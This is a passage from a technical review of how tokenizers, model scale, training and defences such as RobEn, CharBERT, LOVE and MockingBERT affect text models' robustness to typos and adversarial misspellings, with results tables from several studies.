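so the decay rate k describes the whole curve.

| | Words deleted | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate k | 1.41 to 1.57 | 5.68 to 8.70 |
| Score retained at ε = 0.1 | 87 to 89% | 51 to 63% |
| Variation between models | 2.2% | 14.2% |

The last row is the standard deviation of the models' retained scores divided by their mean, averaged over all noise levels. The nine models declined almost identically when words were missing, but they lost much more and differed much more from one another when characters changed.

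Ten per cent character noise damages about 41 per cent of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), whereas deleting 10 per cent of words leaves the other 90 per cent unchanged. Part of the difference between the two columns therefore comes from how much text each kind of noise damages.

The decay rates are also only rough summaries. At a rate of 8.70, a model would retain e^(−0.87), or 42 per cent, of its score at 10 per cent noise, but the lowest figure Tao and colleagues report is 51 per cent. The curve is fitted to noise rates up to 50 per cent, so it is a poor guide to the damage from a few typos.

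### How far one edit disturbs the tokens

Tao and colleagues blame re-segmentation for the differences under character noise. They measure it with token-edit distance,

d = Lev(T(s), T(s′)) / |T(s)|,

where T(s) and T(s′) are the token sequences of the clean and noisy text, |T(s)| is the number of clean tokens, and Lev is the Levenshtein distance, counted in tokens instead of characters. When "natuee" replaces "nature", BERT's input changes from one token to three, which takes one replacement and two insertions. Deleting "nature" altogether takes only one edit.

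The table gives the distance for five tokenizers at a noise rate of 10 per cent.

| Tokenizer | Words deleted | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM and BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 |

With every tokenizer, character noise disturbed the token sequence at least six times as much as word deletion did. This helps explain why a given model performs worse under character noise than under word deletion.

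Token-edit distance does not explain which model loses most. GTR-T5 had the lowest decay rate of the nine models, 5.68, even though its tokenizer had the largest token-edit distance. A BGE model had the highest rate, 8.70, though its tokenizer had a smaller distance. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed tokens is only part of the explanation. At the same token-edit distance, a word edit moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as a character edit.

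The paper's other evidence that the tokenizer explains the differences is that models which share one behave more alike. Variation under character noise was 14.2 per cent across all nine models, but 5.6 per cent within a MiniLM group and 8.6 per cent within a group that uses BERT's WordPiece. However, the paper's table of token-edit distances lists MiniLM and BGE, a BERT-based model, under a single WordPiece tokenizer. If the two groups share a tokenizer, something other than the tokenizer must make each group more uniform.

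Pooling the seven models built on MiniLM or BERT gives a fairer test. Their decay rates range from 7.21 to 8.70. The rates vary by about 6.8 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent for all nine models, so the variation still roughly halves. However, leaving out the other two models removes two architectures as well as at least one tokenizer. Models from the same developers also tend to have similar rates, which could reflect shared training. The two MiniLM models have rates of 8.34 and 8.38, and two called E5 have rates of 7.21 and 7.41.

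Tao and colleagues also grouped the errors into longer runs while keeping the share of corrupted characters fixed. As the runs grew from one character to 12, token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and variation between models fell from 14.3 to 5.6 per cent. This fits their explanation, but longer runs also leave more words undamaged, so re-segmentation was not the only thing that changed.

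### A model without subword tokens

CANINE provides a more direct test because each character is a separate unit of its input, so replacing one character changes only one unit.

Tao and colleagues gave CANINE, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) the same contrastive training, which teaches a model to produce similar vectors for sentences with related meanings. For a matching pair with vectors a and b, the standard loss is

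−log [ e^(cos(a, b)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(a, bⱼ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over b and the vectors bⱼ of sentences that do not match. The loss falls as b becomes more similar to a than its rivals are. The constant τ, here 0.05, controls how strongly small differences count.

With 10 per cent character noise, CANINE retained 70 per cent of its similarity score on clean text, while the three subword models retained 49 to 55 per cent, averaging 53. With 10 per cent of words deleted, all four retained 85 to 90 per cent, so CANINE was not more tolerant of every kind of damage.

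The result also suggests that re-segmentation explains only about half of the extra harm that character noise does compared with word deletion. In CANINE, where re-segmentation is impossible, replacing a tenth of the characters still lowered the score by 15 to 20 points more than deleting a tenth of the words, although both change roughly the same share of the input units. For the subword models, the difference was about 32 to 37 points. The rest of the extra harm is presumably due to character noise damaging many more words.

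However, CANINE was pretrained on text in many languages, while the other three models were pretrained on English, and it has a different architecture. The shared contrastive training came afterwards and could not remove those differences. The task was also sentence similarity rather than classification. Tao and colleagues tested the nine public models on sorting news stories by topic, but only with words deleted.

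ELMo would also avoid re-segmentation, since it gives each word a single vector even when the word is misspelled. But unlike CANINE, it uses a character CNN to turn each whole word into a vector before the rest of the network receives it, so CANINE's 70 per cent is not an estimate for ELMo.

### Changing the training but not the tokenizer

The same paper contains strong evidence that training matters. Tao and colleagues measured how eight encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, responded to noise before and after identical contrastive training on 50,000 sentence pairs for 5,000 steps. Each model kept its own tokenizer.

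| Variation between the eight models | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Characters replaced | 29.7% | 13.0% |

Before training, the decay rates for deleted words ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. Afterwards they ranged from 1.41 to 1.57, the same range as for the nine public models. The encoders differed in architecture and pretraining task, but a short period of shared training made their responses to deleted words almost identical.

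Under character noise, the training removed more than half of the variation between the models, but they still differed substantially. Tao and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the tokenizers. That is plausible, because differences in architecture or pretraining would probably have shown up under word deletion too. Rebuilding an encoder with a different tokenizer would have settled the matter, but they did not do this.

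Models that respond alike could all be equally fragile. To make BERT more robust, Tao and colleagues added noise to its contrastive training. They trained two BERT models, and for one they replaced half of the matching pairs with pairs made of a clean sentence and a misspelled version of it. The model trained on misspellings had a decay rate of 6.2 under character noise, compared with 8.4 for the other. At 10 per cent noise, it retained 59 per cent of its score instead of 52, but it scored slightly lower on clean text.

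This gain of seven points is smaller than CANINE's lead of about 17 over the subword models, but in the earlier translation experiments, noise training helped far more than character input. One likely reason is that the German translation network trained on text with an error in every word, while Tao and colleagues' BERT had noisy sentences in only half of its training pairs, and only during a short final stage. They did not train CANINE on noise, so their experiment can't show whether character input and noise training together would add up the two gains, which was the aim of the denoising autoencoder for toxic comments.

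They did test noise training on classification, with two larger models from the Qwen2.5 family. One set of models was trained on clean examples and the other on examples that included character noise. Each table cell gives accuracy after ordinary training, then after noise training.

| Model and task | Clean text | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news topics | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
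| 1.5 billion parameters, film reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7 billion parameters, news topics | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7 billion parameters, film reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Noise training clearly helped all four classifiers only at 30 per cent noise, where about 83 per cent of five-letter words contained an error. Tao and colleagues emphasize these gains, but the results at 10 per cent noise were mixed. They also describe clean accuracy as preserved, though it fell by three or four points in two of the four comparisons.

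### Fourteen tokenizers with the same training

*TokSuite*, first released in December 2025, holds the training fixed and varies the tokenizer. Its 14 language models each have about a billion parameters, not counting their token vectors. They share an architecture, and each was trained on about 100 billion tokens from the same mixture of text in five languages. Where two tokenizers have a token in common, both models start with the same vector for it. The tokenizers come from well-known models and range from ByT5's, which uses single bytes, to ones with more than 250,000 tokens.

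The test starts from 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", each with four possible answers. Native speakers translated the questions and wrote altered versions with typing errors, scanning errors, missing spaces and many other changes. A model's score is the share of its accuracy on the unaltered questions that it loses on the altered ones (1 minus retention).

The tokenizers handle a typo differently. When "doctor" becomes "doctro", the multilingual BERT (mBERT) tokenizer replaces a single token with `doc` and `##tro`, and GPT-2's produces `doct` and `ro`. ByT5's tokenizer gives the model the same six letters with the last two swapped.

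The table shows the English results for selected tokenizers. The "all noise" column also includes scanning errors, lookalike characters, and missing letters and spaces.

| Tokenizer | Clean accuracy | Lost to all noise | Lost to keyboard errors | Lost to typos such as "doctro" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 88% | 10% | 22% | 8% |
| Comma | 95% | 11% | 5% | 20% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 90% | 14% | 19% | 17% |
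| Llama-3.2 | 100% | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| Qwen-3 | 95% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| mBERT (WordPiece) | 93% | 18% | 24% | 11% |
| Aya | 97% | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Average of all 14 | 95% | 15% | 18% | 15% |

ByT5's English results suggest that finer input units do not protect a model. It has the finest units of the models compared, but its overall loss to noise was about average, and its losses to keyboard errors and typos were slightly above average. It did better in Turkish, where words often carry several endings. It lost 13 per cent to keyboard errors, compared with an average of 24, and 11 per cent to typos, compared with 17.

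TokenMonster, the most robust tokenizer overall, has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, learned from English text alone. It looks ahead before choosing where to split the text and limits the number of ways the same word can appear. *TokSuite* suggests that this consistency explains its robustness. But the model using TokenMonster had the lowest accuracy on clean text. If its loss of 10 per cent applies to its clean English score, it answered about 79 per cent of the noisy questions correctly, compared with about 85 per cent for the model using Llama-3.2's tokenizer.

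The rankings also change with the kind of error. Comma's tokenizer was the best on keyboard errors and among the worst on other typos, while mBERT's was the worst on keyboard errors and better than average on other typos. Both kinds of error can split a familiar word into strange tokens, so it is hard to see why a tokenizer would protect against only one.

Chance may account for much of this. The English part of the test has 1,180 examples spread over 42 kinds of change, or about 28 for each, so one more wrong answer can change a score by three or four points. *TokSuite* also trained its Llama-3.2 model from three different random starting points. The losses to English noise were 9, 9 and 14 per cent. That gap of five points is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers. (The main results list the original Llama-3.2 model's loss as 15 per cent, but the comparison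 of starting points lists the same model at 9.)

The fixed token budget also meant that the models trained on different amounts of text. A byte holds less text than a word fragment, so ByT5's model trained on about 100 gigabytes and the others on 216 to 477. To check whether this mattered, *TokSuite* retrained four of the subword models on identical text. Their losses from English noise ranged from 12 to 15 per cent, compared with 11 to 16 before, and the model with Comma's tokenizer no longer had the smallest loss. The check did not include ByT5's model, which had trained on the least text.

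*TokSuite* suggests that tokenizers that keep words whole are more vulnerable to typos, and the example of "doctro" makes this plausible. However, the paper reports no significant correlation between robustness and its measures of how finely a tokenizer splits text, so its scores do not confirm the explanation.

### The same tokenizer in different models

Models with the same tokenizer can lose very different amounts of accuracy to typos, which suggests that the tokenizer does not largely determine robustness. *TokSuite* tested both its own models and public models that use some of the same tokenizers. Its own model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer lost 16 per cent of its accuracy to English noise. Gemma-2-2B, which has the same tokenizer but which Google trained on 2 trillion tokens, lost only 2 per cent.

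*TokSuite* describes the improvement from longer training and larger size as modest. That fits the average over all kinds of change, many of which have little to do with typing mistakes. Unusual Unicode styles, such as letters inside circles, still caused severe losses in most public models. The improvement was large for English noise, where the average loss was 6 per cent for the multilingual public models and 15 per cent for the 14 controlled ones. But the questions were very easy, so a well-trained model may have answered them from a few undamaged words.

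Testing one model at different stages of its training controls for even more differences, because the tokenizer, architecture and size stay the same. When Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2 programming problems cut into unusual tokens, its failure rate fell early in pretraining and again, sharply, when the model was trained on examples of good answers. The model must therefore have acquired its tolerance of unfamiliar tokens through training.

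Re-segmentation is therefore a good explanation of why one wrong letter can do so much damage to a subword model. It doesn't explain as well why some subword models handle misspellings better than others, because models with the same tokenizer can differ as much as models with different tokenizers.

### Larger models

A larger model might learn enough about spelling that its tokenizer no longer matters. *TokSuite* tested this by training models of three sizes with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer. The losses in the table are percentages of accuracy on clean text.

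| | 300 million parameters | 1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, English | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Lost to noise, English | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Lost to noise, other languages | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| Lost to all changes, average | 26% | 26% | 22% |

*TokSuite* concludes from the last row that scale makes little difference, but noise, which includes typing errors, was the exception. The English loss fell by more than half between the smallest and largest models. The uncertainty about the 1-billion-parameter model casts doubt on the middle figure but not on the overall trend.

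The public Qwen3 models also lose less to noise as they get larger, though the improvement soon levels off. With English noise, the loss was 12 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 6 per cent at 1.7 billion and 1 per cent at 4 billion. The three larger models, which have up to 30 billion parameters, ranged from a 4 per cent loss to a 3 per cent gain.

Tao and colleagues found no such benefit among 18 language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They did not measure accuracy, however. They compared each model's probabilities for the next token after a clean sentence, p, with those after a noisy one, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

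JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2,

which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and about 0.69 if they have nothing in common.

With 10 per cent character noise, the divergence ranged from 0.241 for Llama-2-7B to 0.363 for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 family, it mostly rose with size:

| Parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
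|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.306 | 0.318 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.362 |

These models share a tokenizer, yet their divergences cover nearly half the range found across all 18 models. Training also affected divergence, which was 0.266 for Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training and 0.318 with it.

A larger divergence does not necessarily mean more mistakes. Suppose noise makes two models switch from one word to another. One model goes from 90 per cent confidence in the first word to 90 per cent in the second, and the other makes the same switch at 60 per cent. Both change their answer, but the divergence is 0.37 for the more confident model and 0.02 for the less confident one. If larger or instruction-trained models are more confident, they could have higher divergences without being wrong more often.

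Tests that measure accuracy give mixed results on whether larger models are more robust. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found that larger models in two families lost less accuracy on heavily altered French text. Keyboard typos did the most damage, lowering the six models' accuracy by between 0.89 and 4.02 points. But larger models did not consistently keep their probabilities more accurate, which matters when a moderator uses a classifier's confidence to decide which messages to check. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear correlation between size and robustness to typos, and its results depended on both the model and the dataset.

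Larger models also seem to lose somewhat less accuracy when only the tokens change. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split correctly spelled text into unusual tokens. On multilingual question answering, Qwen3's relative loss fell from 14.65 per cent with 4 billion parameters to 10.84 per cent with 14 billion. On mathematics problems, where the two models scored almost the same on normally tokenized text, it fell from 21.09 to 16.21 per cent.

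Even a model that handles unfamiliar tokens well can fail on Japanese typos. People usually type Japanese in Latin letters, which a program converts into Japanese characters. If someone types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation), the program can produce a nonsensical string that shares no characters with the intended word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) simulated such mistakes in 384 four-choice questions.

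| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with wrong keys | Share of above-chance accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, 0.5 billion parameters | 35.2% | 33.1% | 79% |
| Sarashina, 1 billion | 43.8% | 40.6% | 83% |
| Sarashina, 3 billion | 69.8% | 63.8% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 70.8% | 61.5% | 80% |

The last column subtracts the 25 per cent that random guessing would score, because the smallest model had little accuracy to lose. After this correction, the Sarashina models improve slightly with size, but the much larger GPT-OSS does no better than the smallest of them. GPT-OSS comes from a different developer, so its training may explain this.

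Korean typos also remain a problem for much larger models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Errors in single letters (jamo) lowered both models' accuracy more than missing spaces did, as they had in smaller models. The paper concludes that a lack of scale does not cause the weakness. However, the shared pattern doesn't show that the losses are equally large at every size. A larger model could be much more robust and still lose more accuracy to wrong letters than to missing spaces.

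## Whether a defence makes the choice of embedding unimportant

With a perfect spelling corrector, a classifier would never receive a typo, and its developer could choose the embedding with the highest accuracy on clean text. Real defences are not perfect, but they might be good enough. To make the choice of embedding unimportant, a defence would have to recover most of the accuracy lost to misspellings, reduce accuracy on clean text only slightly, and leave the accuracy gaps between models no larger on misspelled text than on clean text.

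### One code for many spellings

Pruthi and colleagues' word recognizer protected BERT partly by reducing the number of distinct inputs an adversary could produce. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced a defence based on that idea, RobEn, which replaces every word with a code before the classifier receives it. If a word and all its misspellings have the same code, misspelling the word can't change the prediction.

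1. RobEn starts from 100,000 common English words.
2. It links two words if the same string could be a typo of both. "At" and "aunt" have a link because "aut" could be either.
3. It sorts linked words into groups. Each group's code is its most common member.
4. A string outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most common word it could be a typo of. If there is no such word, it gets the marker that stands for a hidden word in BERT's pretraining.
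5. BERT is then fine-tuned on coded text, and at test time it receives only coded text.

The adversary may make one edit inside every word, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. This gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible misspellings and the average film-review sentence about 10⁹⁷, too many to test on an ordinary BERT. RobEn maps all the misspellings of a sentence to a few coded sentences, and to just one for 66 per cent of film-review sentences. Jones and colleagues could therefore run the classifier on every coded version and calculate its exact accuracy against the worst possible misspelling.

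### Stability and fidelity

Larger groups give the adversary fewer codes to choose from (stability), but they also make it harder for the classifier to tell words apart (fidelity). Jones and colleagues illustrate this with "at", "abet", "aunt", "about" and "abrupt". Suppose that 60 per cent of the occurrences of these five words are "at", 36 per cent "about", 2 per cent "aunt", and 1 per cent each "abet" and "abrupt". (These frequencies are invented.)

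Stability depends on how many codes a word and its typos can receive, averaged over all occurrences. The ideal is 1. The loss of fidelity is the squared distance between each word's own vector and the average vector of its group. With the simple vectors that Jones and colleagues use, this equals the probability that two random occurrences with the same code are different words. RobEn looks for groups that minimize

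cost = 0.7 × (average number of codes) + 0.3 × (loss of fidelity).

| Groups | Average number of codes | Loss of fidelity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| at, aunt, abet / about, abrupt | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Every word separate | 1.06 | 0 | 0.74 |

With one group, the adversary can't change any word's code, but the classifier can't distinguish "at" from "about". With five groups, the adversary can give "abet" the code for "at" (by writing "abt"), "about" ("abot") or "aunt" ("auet"). With two groups, "abet" is the only word whose code can change, and this matters little because the word is rare.

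RobEn starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly makes the merger that lowers its objective function most. A simpler version groups all words connected by a chain of links, however long. "At" and "about" then share a code because both are linked to "abet", even though no single string could be a typo of both.

### What the codes cost

Jones and colleagues tested RobEn with BERT on six tasks, including film-review sentiment and several that compare two sentences. The table gives average accuracy.

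| System | Clean text | Misspellings found by a search | Worst possible misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| BERT behind a word recognizer | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| RobEn, all linked words together | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, balanced groups | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The search covered only a few misspellings of each word, so a better search could lower the first three systems' scores further. Even against this weak search, the recognizer scored 36 points below RobEn's worst case.

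RobEn lowered clean accuracy by 10.1 points, but the recognizer lowered it by 8.0 points and protected BERT far less. By the break-even formula for noise training, q > c / (c + g), RobEn raises overall accuracy once more than about 13 per cent of texts come from an adversary this thorough. A developer who expects only occasional typos would do better without it.

The loss of accuracy on clean text ranged from 3.9 points on one paraphrase task to 15.5 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The loss also depends on which edits the defence has to cover. When the adversary could only rearrange the inner letters of words, far fewer words had to share a code. The simpler version of RobEn then scored 81.4 per cent on both clean and attacked text, while an undefended BERT fell to 15.7 per cent under attack.

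### Correcting the text or changing the model

CharBERT changes BERT rather than the input text. It adds a character channel, a recurrent network that runs over all the characters of the input and produces a vector for each token. After every Transformer layer, CharBERT combines this channel with the ordinary token channel and separates them again. During pretraining, Ma and colleagues misspelled 15 per cent of the words and trained the character channel to predict the originals.

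Their comparison covered CharBERT, an ordinary BERT, a BERT trained on noisy text, and a BERT whose input first passed through Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer. Random errors affected about half of the words in the first two tasks and 23 per cent in the third. Each cell gives the score on clean text, then on misspelled text.

| Task | BERT | BERT behind recognizer | BERT with noise training | CharBERT |
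|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 90.7 → 63.4 | 84.0 → 76.1 | 90.8 → 75.8 | 91.7 → 80.1 |
| Named-entity recognition | 91.2 → 60.8 | 82.5 → 67.8 | 90.7 → 71.5 | 91.8 → 76.1 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 76.3 → 50.1 | 63.5 → 55.2 | 76.6 → 52.4 | 78.6 → 56.3 |

On misspelled text, the recognizer helped about as much as noise training, but it lowered scores on clean text by 6.7 to 12.8 points. By the same formula, it would help overall only if at least 35 per cent of texts were this badly misspelled in the first task, 55 per cent in the second and 72 per cent in the third. This may be partly because Ma and colleagues used a recognizer trained on film reviews, which would have had little chance to learn the names in news stories.

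CharBERT had the highest score in every column of the comparison, on both clean and misspelled text. Most of its advantage came from learning to restore misspelled words. Without that training, its score on misspelled text in the first task fell from 80.1 to 68.3, compared with BERT's 63.4. CharBERT's lead is evidence against choosing an embedding for its accuracy on clean text and leaving typos to a corrector. But the errors were random, so the comparison doesn't show how well CharBERT would perform against an adversary.

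### New vectors for broken words

Pretraining CharBERT took an estimated five days on two graphics processors. *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek, 2022) describes an addition to BERT that requires less computation. LOVE is a small network that produces a vector for a word from its characters and subword tokens. Whenever BERT's tokenizer splits a word, LOVE replaces the vectors of all the pieces with a single vector, which BERT's layers then process.

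LOVE is trained on words that have a token of their own. If it were given "natuee", for example, training would pull its output towards BERT's vector for "nature" and push it away from the vectors of other words. Some of those other words are chosen because they have a similar spelling but a different meaning, such as "dispelling" for "misspelling". The version for BERT has about 16 million parameters.

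On film-review sentences, LOVE had no effect on BERT's clean accuracy and recovered between a fifth and a third of the loss from typos.

| Typos per sentence | BERT | BERT with LOVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 77.2% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 73.6% |

LOVE did less well at finding names in news stories. Chen and colleagues simulated scanning errors at several rates, and LOVE helped only at rates of 50 per cent or more. On clean text it lowered BERT's F1 from 91.2 to 89.9, probably because it treats every split word as unknown, including correctly spelled names. Ma and colleagues found that BERT's tokenizer split only 17.8 per cent of the words in the same news stories, but that these contained 45.3 per cent of the names. LOVE discards what BERT had learned about those names from their pieces.

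Chen and colleagues also tried simple correction with fastText, replacing each corrupted word with the closest of 20,000 known words. This beat LOVE on three of four datasets with scanning errors but took 380 seconds per 10,000 words, compared with 0.9 seconds for LOVE.

### A replacement for the tokenizer

In *MockingBERT*, Jezabek and Singh (2022) replace BERT's tokenizer and its table of token vectors with a network that reads characters. For each character, the network estimates whether a token ends there and, if so, what vector the token should have. They ran BERT's tokenizer on 64,000 correctly spelled sentences, misspelled the sentences, and trained the network to reproduce the original vectors from the misspelled text. The rest of the classifier stays the same, even if it was never trained on typos.

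The attack targets words that are much more common in one class of review than another. It misspells up to ten of them, trying up to four misspellings of each and keeping the most damaging. A second version can also split words with a space or join neighbouring words. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy on clean text, under the first version, and under the second.

| Defence | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Yelp reviews |
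|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 / 42.2 / 38.8 | 88.0 / 60.6 / 58.6 | 95.2 / 71.2 / 70.4 |
| RobEn, balanced groups | 75.8 / 72.6 / 33.8 | 78.6 / 72.0 / 53.8 | 90.4 / 86.4 / 71.0 |
| MockingBERT | 86.2 / 57.0 / 56.8 | 86.8 / 70.6 / 69.0 | 95.2 / 88.6 / 89.8 |

MockingBERT reduced accuracy on clean text much less than RobEn did. Against the second attack, it recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on film reviews and nearly four-fifths on Yelp reviews. RobEn did far better on film-review sentences as long as the adversary did not change the spaces. Each result comes from 500 texts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

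Reading characters alone did not protect the classifier. When Jezabek and Singh trained MockingBERT's network only on correct spelling, it scored 56.4 per cent on full film reviews under the first attack, below the undefended BERT's 60.6. Training it on misspelled words, but not on altered spaces, raised the score to 74.4 per cent. That same network scored 60.2 per cent when the attack could alter spaces. MockingBERT, like noise-trained classifiers, therefore depends on training with the kind of error the attack uses.

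### Correct words that look like mistakes

A corrector can mistake a rare word for a typo because the two look much alike. Chen and colleagues point out that changing "aleph" to "alpha" could ruin a mathematical statement. The classifier then receives an ordinary word, and nothing in its input shows that the corrector changed it.

Some words have no single correct spelling to restore. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of "labor" and "labour", which a classifier should treat alike without counting either as an error. A misspelling can also be evidence about who wrote a text. Someone who types "allñow" for "allow" probably has a Spanish keyboard, where ñ is next to l. A program that tries to identify a text's author could use that clue, but a corrector would remove it.

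RobEn does not have to guess the intended word, but it still discards distinctions between words. In the example above, the classifier would receive "at" in place of "aunt". It can partly adapt because its training text contains the same substitutions. Jones and colleagues say that a perfect corrector would preserve more meaning than their codes do. But existing correctors make mistakes, and an adversary can search for a misspelling that causes a harmful one. To guarantee the classifier's accuracy with such a corrector, a developer would have to check every possible misspelling.

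### Attackers who know the defence

RobEn's guarantee covers only edits inside words. When Jezabek and Singh's attack could alter spaces, BERT with RobEn scored lower than BERT with no defence on both kinds of film review. An adversary who knew that a classifier used RobEn would only need to alter spaces. The Charmer attack defeated Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer in a similar way, by editing the first and last letters of words, which the recognizer relied on.

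Developers can add rules to undo known disguises, as *Baszta* does for a Polish safety classifier. Before classification, a clean-up program converts Greek and Cyrillic lookalikes to Latin letters, rejoins spaced-out words, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. Across six disguises, this raised average F1 from 0.405 to 0.473, compared with 0.496 on undisguised text. It cancelled the effect of lookalikes. When several disguises were combined, it recovered only about half of the loss, raising F1 from 0.343 to 0.426. *Baszta* acknowledges that the rules undo disguises its own developers created, so the test doesn't show how well they would work against an adversary who adapted to the rules.

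### Correction by language models

A large language model might correct misspellings better, since it can use the whole text to work out what a word should be. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, using yes-or-no questions about a passage and school mathematics problems. They misspelled a tenth of the words, then tried several repairs before Llama-3.1-8B answered. The table gives the percentage of the lost accuracy that each repair recovered. A negative figure means the repair lowered accuracy further.

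| Repair | Yes/no, wrong keys | Yes/no, swapped letters | Mathematics, wrong keys | Mathematics, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | 30 | −10 | 13 | −29 |
| The same model rewrites the text | −600 | −620 | 50 | 0 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model rewrites it | 114 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No method worked consistently, but these percentages make some small differences look larger than they are, because each test had only 100 questions. Wrong-key typos made the smaller model answer ten fewer yes-or-no questions correctly, so the spell-checker's 30 per cent was only three answers.

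When the smaller model rewrote the text, its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 73 to 13 per cent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to changes to the passage that the question depended on. Random guessing would get about half of such questions right, so many of the replies may not have contained a usable answer.

Zhu and colleagues also built a repair program that flagged suspicious words and replaced each with a similar word from a vocabulary. It was good at finding misspelled words but restored the correct word only 67 to 70 per cent of the time, and classification accuracy did not clearly improve in any of eight tests. They argue that a wrong but fluent word can do more harm than a misspelled one because it doesn't look like an error.

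Some of these difficulties are specific to mathematics. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, and no corrector can detect the error, whereas "wondwrful" is still recognisable as "wonderful". Correction may therefore work better for sentiment or toxicity classification than it did for mathematics.

Other recent defences use a language model without having it rewrite the text. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes one that hides some tokens and has a masked language model such as BERT fill them in. This improved accuracy under several attacks, including the typo attack DeepWordBug. Another, DiffuseDef, leaves the text unchanged and removes noise from the vectors the language model passes to the classifier.

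### Different embeddings behind the same defence

Jezabek and Singh attacked both BERT and RoBERTa under each defence, which allows a direct test of whether a defence makes the choice of embedding unimportant. The table shows RoBERTa's lead over BERT in percentage points, averaged over their five review datasets.

| Defence | Clean text | Misspelled words | Misspelled words and altered spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
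| None | 1.8 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| RobEn, balanced groups | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| MockingBERT | 1.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

RobEn came closest to making the choice of embedding unimportant. While the adversary kept to the rules, the two models were 1.8 points apart, the same as on clean text without a defence. We would expect this, since RobEn gives both models almost the same words however the adversary spells them. Once the adversary could alter spaces, most of the difference returned. MockingBERT roughly halved RoBERTa's lead under the second attack, but the lead was still more than twice as large as on clean text.

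LOVE also narrowed the gap in scores between two very different embeddings. On film-review sentences with a 50 per cent rate of scanning errors, BERT led fastText by 18.0 points without LOVE and by 3.2 with it. At a 90 per cent error rate, fastText with LOVE scored 67.2 per cent and BERT with LOVE 63.3, even though BERT had been 9.4 points ahead on clean text.

A developer who chose between BERT and RoBERTa by clean accuracy would have picked RoBERTa, which was also usually more accurate under attack when both models were defended. This is weak support for relying on clean accuracy, because RoBERTa also led without any defence. Comparing ELMo with BERT would be a harder test, because which of them loses less accuracy depends on the kind of noise, but none of these experiments tested ELMo with the same defence as BERT.
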